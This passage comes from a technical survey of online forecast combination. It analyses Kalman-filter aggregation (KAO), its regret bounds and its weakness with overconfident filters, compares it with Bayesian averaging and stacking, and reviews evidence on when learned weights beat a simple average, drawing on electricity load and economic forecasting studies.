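Suppose two filters forecast 10 and 14, with predicted variances of 4 and 9 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined forecast is 10.8, and the substitute losses are 4 − 0.64 = 3.36 and 9 − 10.24 = −1.24. With η = 0.1, the weight on the forecast of 14 rises from 0.20 to 0.28, although its predicted variance is more than twice the other's. The best-filter version would have reduced it to 0.13. The increase makes sense because, if both variances are correct, the conditional mean must be 11.375, which is above the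 combined forecast.

If the excess losses never exceed G in size, Hoeffding's lemma gives

**regret ≤ G√(2T ln K)**,

with η = √(2 ln K / T)/G.

For a single algorithm that does both, Adjakossa and colleagues put the predicted excess losses into BOA's surrogate and give each filter its own learning rate. With fixed rates this isn't quite enough, because the bound for the best combination needs rates that shrink with T, while the bound for the best filter needs constant ones. Adaptive rates solve the problem:

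η(k,t) = √( ln K / (1 + d(k,1)² + … + d(k,t)²) ),

where d(k,t) is the excess loss computed from the predicted variances. The regret is then of order √T against the best combination, and against the best filter it grows only through ln ln T. The constants are large, though. The next table gives the bounds for ten filters with D = 1 and G = 4, the largest excess loss that D allows.

| Version of KAO | Comparator | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
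|---|---|---|---|
| Best filter | Best filter | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Best combination | Best combination | 271 | 2,714 |
| Adaptive | Best filter | 2,934 | 3,548 |
| Adaptive | Best combination | 2,268 | 24,912 |

Any learner whose forecasts stay within D of the mean has regret of at most D²T, which is 1,000 in the first column of numbers. The adaptive version's bound therefore adds no guarantee at 1,000 rounds. Adjakossa and colleagues note that finer tuning of the rates could reduce the constant.

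The theorem for the adaptive version also requires the product of the learning rate and the next excess loss to stay below 1/2. With ten filters, the first learning rate is 1.52, so the first excess loss must be below 0.33. A forecaster working in megawatts would have to rescale the data.

### What if every model is right?

The theorems assume that all K state-space models are correct at the same time. Taken literally, this makes all K forecasts identical, so there is nothing to combine. If a filter's model is exactly right, including its starting values, its forecast and predicted variance are the outcome's conditional mean and variance given the past. Each has only one value given the same past, so all the filters must agree on both, and KAO's weights never change.

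The proof compares all filters given the same past. If each filter had seen different data, they could disagree and still be right, like the two doctors with different test results.

Adjakossa and colleagues concede that real observations are very unlikely to satisfy the assumption, but they say it is needed to guarantee a bound when outcomes are unbounded.

The best-filter version holds under a weaker condition, that no filter's predicted variance is below its true predictive risk. Exp-concavity then still keeps the learner's risk below the mix loss of the predicted variances, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The learner's total risk is at most any filter's total predicted variance plus 2D² ln K. So the regret bound against a good filter holds if that filter's variance is right and the others' are too large. The bound may fail if any filter's predicted variance is too small.

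### Overconfident filters

Suppose a quantity follows a random walk with Q = 1, and each round's outcome measures it with a noise variance of 1. One filter uses the correct Q, while a slow filter uses Q = 0.01. In the steady state:

| | Predicted error variance | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct filter | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Slow filter | 1.11 | 6.57 |

KAO's best-filter version shifts weight to the slow filter. With η = 0.01 and equal starting weights, the slow filter has more than 99.9% of the weight after 500 rounds, whatever the outcomes are. Exponential weights on the realised losses would shift weight towards the correct filter.

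The same thing happens whenever filters have the same inputs, starting variance and noise variance but different Q. A smaller Q always gives a smaller predicted variance, so this version of KAO can't learn how fast the coefficients move.

It has a similar problem with ridge regression, which the filter computes when Q is zero. Adjakossa and colleagues suggest that aggregation could replace cross-validation for choosing the penalty and the starting guess. But cross-validation compares forecasts with outcomes, and the predicted variance doesn't depend on the outcomes. Two filters with the same penalty but different starting guesses always have the same predicted variance, so the best-filter version always gives them equal weights. If the penalties differ, it always gives more weight to the filter with the stronger one. The best-combination version uses the forecasts, but only their distances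 from one another.

A training period gives some protection. KAO needs a σ² for every filter, and Adjakossa and colleagues propose estimating it from the filter's mean squared error over an initial period. In the random-walk example, this estimate would be 2.62 for the correct filter and 6.57 for the slow one. The predicted variances would then be 6.85 and 7.26, giving the correct filter a slight advantage. The gap is small because the mean squared error already includes the uncertainty about the coefficients, and multiplying by 1 + z·Pz adds it again. The protection also ends with the training period, because σ² stays the same even if a filter starts to fail later.

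### Scoring the whole predictive distribution

A learner can use the predicted variances and still check them against the outcomes. A Kalman filter's forecast is a normal distribution with mean x(k,t) and variance S(k,t), so the learner can multiply each weight by the density that this distribution gives to the actual outcome. This is *Bayesian model averaging*. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, explain that it is the same as exponential weights with the logarithmic score and a particular learning rate, which is η = 1. Apart from a constant, filter k's loss is

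½ ln S(k,t) + (y(t) − x(k,t))² / (2S(k,t)).

A small S reduces the first term but increases the penalty for every large error. In the random-walk example, the average loss is 0.98 for the correct filter and 3.02 for the slow one, so the slow filter loses nearly all its weight within a few rounds.

Bayesian model averaging has a different weakness. Waxman and colleagues explain that its weights eventually concentrate on a single model. This is ideal if that model generated the data, but it can be much worse than a mixture if none of the models did. Their alternative, *online Bayesian stacking*, searches for the fixed mixture of distributions with the best total logarithmic score.

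Choosing the stacking weights is the same problem as choosing an investment portfolio. The density that model k assigns to the outcome corresponds to stock k's return, and the weights correspond to the shares of wealth in each stock. The logarithm of the final wealth is then the mixture's total score, so the regret bounds of existing portfolio algorithms also apply to stacking.

One of them, Soft-Bayes, is a slower form of Bayesian averaging. If two equally weighted models assign densities of 0.1 and 0.3 to the outcome, Bayesian averaging changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.75. Soft-Bayes with a learning rate of 0.1 moves them a tenth of the way, to 0.475 and 0.525. Its regret bound needs no lower limit on the densities, unlike the optimal bounds for exponentiated gradient and the Online Newton Step.

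Waxman and colleagues found that stacking did better than Bayesian averaging in every case they tested, and also better than a version that forgets old data. Their models included Gaussian processes, neural networks and volatility models. They did not compare stacking with KAO.

### Tracking a random walk

Even with correct predicted variances, KAO's guarantee for the best combination depends on G, the limit on the excess losses. Adjakossa and colleagues derive a bound on G for the case where each filter tracks a coefficient that follows a random walk. The variance of the coefficients after T rounds is proportional to T, and so is the bound on G. The regret bound G√(2T ln K) is then of order T^(3/2).

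This bound is useless because it allows the regret per round to grow like √T. It is weaker than the D²T bound that holds for any weights when the forecasts stay within D of the mean, as Adjakossa and colleagues assume here.

They add that no existing regret bound seemed to apply to this setting because the outcomes are unbounded. The growing-range algorithm of Korotin and colleagues now covers part of this setting. Its bound depends on the largest squared error, which grows slowly if the filters' errors are normal with bounded variances, even though the random walk itself is unbounded. But it bounds regret only against the best expert, not against the best convex combination.

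### A simulation with 28 filters

Adjakossa and colleagues built artificial data from real hourly records of French electricity production and weather between 2013 and 2017. The simulated consumption depended on the square of the temperature and the cube of gas production, with coefficients that followed a random walk. One filter used these two inputs, and 27 others used different combinations of the available variables. They refitted the filters every 500 hours on all the data available by then.

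They compared KAO with *opera*, a package for the programming language R that contains exponential weights, MLpol and BOA. The results for one simulated series were:

| Target | KAO's mean squared error | Mean squared error with opera |
|---|---|---|
| Best filter | 66.507 | 253.06 |
| Best convex combination | 65.02 | 223.37 (BOA) |

The best filter had an error of 66.503, so KAO matched it almost exactly. Over 100 simulated data sets, KAO also had the lowest errors for both targets. Adjakossa and colleagues attribute the advantage to KAO's use of the models behind the forecasts and suggest that the other methods were unstable because the outcomes were unbounded.

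The comparison favours KAO in two ways. First, for the results in the table, the researchers tried a grid of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest error on the same data, which no forecaster could do in advance. If the predicted variances had favoured a bad filter, this search would have selected a learning rate near zero, which keeps the weights almost equal. Second, the pool contained the true model, which is the best case for a method that relies on the filters' own variances.

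However, choosing the learning rate in hindsight can't fully explain such a close match. The predicted variances were also a good guide in this simulation. If they had ranked a much worse filter first, no learning rate would have brought KAO so close to the best filter.

### Correcting black-box forecasts

Most experts aren't Kalman filters and don't come with a predicted variance. Adjakossa and colleagues deal with this by giving each expert a small filter of its own. The filter for expert k has three inputs: the number 1, the expert's forecast f(k,t), and the expert's last error, e(k,t−1) = y(t−1) − f(k,t−1). The corrected forecast is

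b₀ + b₁ f(k,t) + b₂ e(k,t−1),

where the three coefficients follow random walks. KAO then combines the corrected forecasts, using the small filters' predicted variances.

Suppose an expert forecasts 50 gigawatts today and was 4 gigawatts too high yesterday. If the coefficients are 0, 1 and 0.5, the corrected forecast is 48. An expert who is always too high by the same amount gradually gets a negative b₀. The correction works even if all the experts share the bias.

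The regressions in MELO do something similar, but each one uses all the forecasts at once. A separate filter for each expert can't detect that two experts' errors offset each other, so the aggregation step has to do it. But the separate filters are smaller. Ten filters with three coefficients each have ten 3 × 3 covariance matrices, or 90 entries in total, while a joint filter for all 30 coefficients has one matrix with 900 entries. The joint filter would also require a model of how changes in the different experts' coefficients are related.

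KAO's weights now depend partly on past outcomes, because the last error is one of the inputs. But a large error mainly increases the uncertainty for the next round, whether or not the filter's variance was right. Using the last error this way is a weaker check on the filter than comparing its predicted variance with the errors.

### The French load test

Adjakossa and colleagues tested the method on ten black-box forecasts of daily electricity consumption in France. They estimated each filter's variances on the first half of the data and compared the aggregation rules on the second half. For confidentiality, they divided every root mean squared error by that of the best fixed convex combination.

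They also tried a simpler autoregressive correction of the experts. It gives no estimate of the risk, so KAO couldn't use it.

| Method | Kalman correction, gradient trick | Kalman correction, no gradient trick | Autoregressive correction, gradient trick | Autoregressive correction, no gradient trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAO | 1.05 | 1.07 | – | – |
| MLpol | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| BOA | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
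| Plain mean | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Best expert | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With the gradient trick, KAO leads MLpol by 0.01, but both figures are rounded to two decimals, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. KAO's advantage is clearer without the trick, but MLpol and BOA are then designed to match the best single expert, whose error is higher than the plain mean's. The preprint contains no significance test and doesn't explain how the researchers chose KAO's learning rate for this comparison.

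The autoregressive results don't support Adjakossa and colleagues' conclusion that all the procedures are less accurate without the Kalman correction. Each set of errors is relative to the best combination of its own corrected experts, so a 1.07 under one correction may be a larger error in megawatts than a 1.07 under the other. Even if the two baselines were equal, BOA and the plain mean would be tied in the comparison with the gradient trick, and BOA without the trick would be better with the autoregressive correction. There are also no results for the uncorrected forecasts, so the benefit of correcting them at all is unknown.

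KAO's weights also changed more smoothly than MLpol's. Adjakossa and colleagues suggest this is because KAO anticipates each expert's performance. But weights that respond little to realised errors will be smooth even when they are wrong, so smoothness isn't evidence of accuracy.

The later French load study by Abélès and colleagues doesn't settle the question. They describe their method as better than the Kalman aggregation of Adjakossa and colleagues, but the rule they tested against weights the filters by realised losses and doesn't use the predicted variance as a score.

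### Learning the filter itself

Regret methods can also replace the filter's model. In steady state, a Kalman filter's forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that shrink exponentially. When the gain is one half, the last ten outcomes have 99.9% of the total weight. A learner can therefore estimate ten weights from the forecast errors and come close to the filter without knowing Q or σ².

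*On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2018) uses gradient descent and measures regret against the best Kalman filter in a family, chosen after the outcomes are known. KAO's best-filter version can't make this comparison, because the comparison requires realised losses.

If the data come from a linear state-space model, a learner can predict nearly as well as a Kalman filter built from the true model. *Online Learning of the Kalman Filter with Logarithmic Regret* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2020) gave the first such guarantee, for a least-squares method whose regret is, with high probability, at most a power of ln T. *Online Learning of Kalman Filtering* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves regret of order ln T for a simpler algorithm based on online convex optimisation, which requires only rough bounds on the noise and the size of the system.

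These results are for predicting the next outcome, but sometimes the target is the hidden quantity itself, such as the underlying inflation rate behind noisy monthly figures. Ye and colleagues prove that in this case, if the model is unknown, any learner who sees only the outcomes has regret that grows at least in proportion to T. As in the model of political forecasts, the observations alone don't determine the scale of the hidden state. A learner who can occasionally request a more informative measurement of the state can achieve regret of order √T, and more requests reduce it further.

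## Do learned weights beat a simple average?

Learned weights usually beat a simple average when some experts are much worse than others and there have been enough outcomes to tell which. When the experts are about equally good, the best weights are nearly equal, and trying to estimate them often gives worse forecasts than taking the average.

Economists have known for decades that a simple average often does better than estimated weights. In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed choosing the weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. They discussed only pairs of forecasts, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Elliott and Liao point out in *Combining Forecasts* (2025) that the simple average often did better even in that first paper.

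The best-known evidence comes from Stock and Watson's *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004), which used quarterly data for 1959–1999 with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average worse than an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values. Combinations often beat the autoregression, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, reacted least to the forecasts' recent performance. This finding became known as the *forecast combination puzzle*.

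### What an error in the weights costs

Suppose two forecasts have errors e₁ and e₂ with mean zero, and the learner gives weight w to the first. The combined error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂. Its variance V(w) is a quadratic function of w, in which w² has the coefficient var(e₁ − e₂). If w* is the best weight, then

**V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² var(e₁ − e₂)**.

An error in the weight increases the combined forecast's error variance by the square of the weight error times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights also have an error, but it doesn't depend on a noisy estimate.

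For example, suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances 1 and 1.2. The best weight on the first forecast is 1.2/2.2 = 0.545, which gives a variance of 0.5455. Equal weights give 0.55, which is less than 1% higher. An estimated weight that is right on average but typically off by more than 0.045 does worse than equal weights.

If the learner estimates the weight by least squares from T past rounds, estimation error adds about V(w*)/T to the expected squared error. In the example, this addition falls below 0.0045 after 120 rounds, or 30 years of quarterly forecasts. When the second variance is r times the first, the learner needs roughly 4r/(r − 1)² rounds to beat the simple average. This number falls quickly as the gap in skill grows, to 24 rounds for r = 1.5 and 8 for r = 2.

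In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues derive the same penalty for a weight that is independent of the new forecasts. They add that an estimated weight is usually correlated with the forecasts, because both come from the same data. The combination can then be biased even if neither forecast is, and it is not guaranteed to beat the individual forecasts.

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) also attributes the puzzle to estimation error. It recommends that anyone who estimates weights ignore the covariances and use only each forecast's mean squared error. Suppose two forecasts have equal variances and normal errors with a correlation of 0.8. After 100 rounds, the standard error is 0.15 for the least-squares weight and 0.03 for the weight based on the two mean squared errors. This may be why Nash's filter, which ignored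 correlations, could still slightly beat equal weights on economists' forecasts.

Regret methods start from equal weights and don't estimate w* directly, but they can also lose to the average. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, exponential weights on the plain losses eventually put all the weight on the first expert. The error variance is then 1, nearly twice that of the average. The gradient trick avoids this in the long run because equal weights are a fixed convex combination. But if all forecasts and outcomes lie in an interval of width 6, its bound on the regret per round falls below 0.0045 only after about 87 million rounds. A learner who adds the simple average to the pool as a third expert and uses exponential weights on the square loss gets the same guarantee after about 17,400 rounds.

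### How much is there to gain?

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. To study how large this gain can be, Elliott and Liao separate the unforeseeable shock that all forecasters share from each forecaster's own noise. The shock doesn't affect the best weights, but it makes them harder to estimate. If we add a shared shock with variance 4 to the earlier example, the correlation between the errors rises from zero to 0.78. The gain from the best weight is still 0.0045, but the learner needs 1,000 rounds instead of 120.

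High correlation doesn't always favour the average. If the correlation is 0.8 but the total variances are still 1 and 1.2, the second forecaster's own noise must be much larger than the first's. The best weight on the first forecaster is then 0.72, and about 43 rounds are enough. If the correlation exceeds 0.91, the first forecaster's best weight is above one and the second's is negative.

In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Elliott and Liao found that forecasters of economic growth had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, even after removing an estimate of the shared shock. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 forecast periods in common. Out of sample, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. The groups overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 6,648 independent groups would.

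They also drew random correlation matrices for forecasters with equal variances, keeping only those with no negative correlations or negative best weights. In the vast majority of cases, the best weights reduced the loss by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past rounds, having to estimate the six free weights raises the loss by about 6%, which is more than nearly all of these reductions. With 200 rounds the increase is 3%, which still exceeds the reduction in 90% of cases.

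Under these restrictions, the gain is largest when the best combination is a simple average of *some* of the forecasts. Elliott and Liao therefore suggest choosing the subset whose average had the lowest past error. The next table gives the mean squared errors from two of their simulations, with eight forecasters and 100 past rounds.

| Pool | Best possible weights | Simple average | Least-squares weights | Chosen subset |
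|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent forecasters and six near-copies of one another | 1.500 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 |
| Seven independent forecasters and one redundant one | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 |

In the first pool, the six near-copies have three quarters of the weight in a simple average, so dropping them reduces the error. In the second, the simple average is already close to the best combination, and even searching for a subset adds more error than it removes.

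### Three weather forecasts for French electricity

De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load*, tested learned weights on a pool of similar experts. They used three weather forecasts, one from Météo-France and two from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each went into the same type of additive model of French electricity demand, with Viking updating the coefficients over time. This produced three load forecasts, which the researchers combined in four ways:

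- **Equal weights.**
- **Fixed weights** that minimised the error in 2021 and 2022. The researchers left out earlier years because the weather forecasts had changed since then.
- **BOA** with the square loss.
- **Temperature-dependent weights**, which favour Météo-France in hot weather and ECMWF in cold weather.

The table gives the root mean squared errors in megawatts for forecasts 24 hours ahead.

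| Forecast | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Météo-France (Arpège) | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| ECMWF (HRES) | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| ECMWF (EPS) | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Equal weights | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights | 1,085 | 961 |
| BOA | 1,090 | 958 |
| Temperature-dependent weights | 1,082 | 960 |

Every combination beat the best single forecast in both years. In 2023, equal weights gave half the improvement of the best combination, and in 2024 they did better than all the learned weights. Over the two years, the error was about 1,057 MW for the best single forecast, 1,029 MW for equal weights and 1,023 MW for the temperature-dependent weights, so equal weights gave about four fifths of the improvement that the temperature-dependent weights did. De Vilmarest and colleagues report no significance test, and the differences of 1 to 4 MW in 2024 are too small to rank the methods.

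The errors in the table imply an average correlation of 0.84 between the three load forecasts' errors in 2023 and 0.81 in 2024. The weakest forecast's error also went from 12% above the best one's in 2023 to 7% above it in 2024, which brought the best weights closer to equal. The fixed weights, fitted to earlier years, were 12 MW better than equal weights in 2023 but 4 MW worse in 2024.

De Vilmarest and colleagues nevertheless chose the fixed weights for the rest of their system because they saw a slight improvement with little extra complexity. Weights may matter more for forecasts a few hours ahead, where load forecasts based on Météo-France were much better than the others. The disagreement between the three forecasts also helped predict uncertainty. Compared with using Météo-France alone, the combined system reduced the loss for the 1% and 99% quantiles by 18% and 11%. Adding the spread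 of the three forecasts to the variance model increased these reductions to 21% and 17%.

### When some experts are much worse

Ballarin and colleagues report much larger gains in their study of US economic growth. Their experts are *echo state networks*, neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only the output layer needs training. Each pool contains 1,000 networks, which predict quarterly growth from 33 monthly and daily indicators. The test covers 48 quarters.

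The next table compares two pools built from the same network design. The networks in the first pool differ only in their random connections. Those in the second also differ in how quickly the effect of old data fades and how strongly training penalises large coefficients. Mean squared errors are relative to that of a constant forecast, the average growth rate in the training data.

| Weights | Random connections only | Settings also vary |
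|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Inverse of recent squared error | 0.727 | 0.802 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |

*Follow-the-leader* copies the expert with the lowest total loss so far. Varying the settings made the simple average worse but the last two methods better. About a fifth of the networks in the second pool had such a strong penalty that their forecasts were close to zero. The simple average includes all of these networks, and its error is higher than the 0.758 that a simple autoregression achieves. A method that can identify the good networks benefits from the wider choice.

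Follow-the-leader is risky, however. It lost to the simple average in two of the study's 16 pools, in one of them by 0.907 to 0.741. AdaHedge beat the average in all 16. But every pool covers the same 48 quarters, so a few unusual quarters could have influenced all the results. In simulations, the advantage of learned weights was generally much smaller when the pool lacked the best possible predictor.

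Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) also combine very unequal experts in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. They want to improve a forecasting model that the user can't retrain, without risking a much worse forecast. They use exponential weights to combine three experts: the original forecast, a version with a correction learned once from training data, and a version with a correction that is continually updated from new errors.

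The first test used four forecasting models on each of seven public datasets, making 28 pairs. Exponential weights reduced the mean squared error of the original forecasts by 4.0% on average and increased it by at most 0.15% in any pair. Equal weights reduced it by 1.5% on average but increased it by 9.1% in the worst pair, which involved exchange rates. In that pair, the continually updated correction raised the error by 65% on its own, and equal weights still gave it a third of the total weight.

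Weighting each expert by the inverse of its recent error, a common choice in economics, helped less than exponential weighting because the weights stayed almost equal. If one expert's average loss is 1 and another's is 1.1, inverse-error weights are 0.52 and 0.48 however long the record. Exponential weights use *total* losses, so with η = 0.1 the better expert's weight is about 22,000 times the other's after 1,000 rounds. Putting nearly all the weight on one expert works well when the experts are all variations on one forecast, since averaging cancels little of their error. For independent experts with similar skill, it would lose most of the benefit of combining.

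### Outcomes that arrive late or change

Kim and colleagues then applied the method to the day-ahead electricity load forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European price zones. The operators report a provisional load within an hour and a settled figure up to three months later. The two figures differ on average by 0.6% in Hungary and 9.4% in Italy.

The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the operators' own forecasts. In the last column, the learner received each settled figure after 30 days.

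| Zone | Learned and scored on provisional loads | Learned on provisional, scored on settled | Learned and scored on settled loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
| Germany | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

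On provisional loads, the learned weights improved the forecast in all seven zones, while equal weights improved it in only four. In Denmark, where the original forecast was the most accurate, the continually updated correction alone raised the error by 85%. The learned combination kept most of its weight on the original forecast.

The middle column is worse because the revision adds the same error to every expert's forecast, and no convex combination can remove it. Old but correct outcomes were more useful than recent, biased ones, except in Hungary, where the two versions hardly differ. The delay still reduced the improvement, which in Italy would have been 68% if the settled figures had arrived immediately.

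A delay also makes fast learning riskier. When Kim and colleagues replaced exponential weights with BOA, the results were similar on provisional loads but worse with the 30-day delay. They attribute this to BOA's learning rates, which shifted the weights strongly towards experts that had done well on outdated outcomes.

Short records are also a problem for learned weights. On weekly flu-like illness data with only 98 to 146 scored forecasts, a correction learned once and then kept fixed had a lower error than the learned weights in all 50 comparisons.

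### Breaks and shared errors

When the experts' relative skill changes, either method can do better, depending on how often it changes. Suppose two experts have independent errors with variances 1 and 4, and the variances then swap. Before the swap, the best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, give a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. Immediately after the swap, those same weights give 2.6, about twice the variance of the simple average. A learner who weights the experts by their squared errors over the last 20 rounds needs about 30 rounds after each swap to make up for this loss, so learned weights beat the simple average only if swaps are further apart than that.

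When the experts differ less in skill, weights estimated from a short window never beat equal weights. For variances of 1 and 1.2, estimating the weight by least squares from the last 20 rounds gives an expected squared error about 0.027 per round above that of the best weights, six times the excess from equal weights. Frequent small changes in relative skill could explain why Stock and Watson's best combinations depended so little on recent performance.

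Luo, Kang and Luo (2025) report in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* that time-varying weights can beat equal weights both on oil prices, which have clear breaks, and on US inflation and growth, which are steadier. Their weights depend on past errors and on how much the models' forecasts differ from one another. Learned weights with the gradient trick also beat the plain mean in the French load test of KAO, where the experts differed in skill.

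When a break gives all experts the same bias, as in the French lockdown, choosing better weights is less useful than correcting the combined forecast. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that in Bates and Granger's original example, the combined forecast's errors are strongly correlated from one round to the next. Adding a fraction of the last error to the next forecast often improved accuracy more than combining had. If successive errors have correlation φ, this correction can reduce their variance by a fraction φ². In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, a correlation of 0.09 would be enough for the correction to reduce variance as much as replacing equal weights with the best ones.
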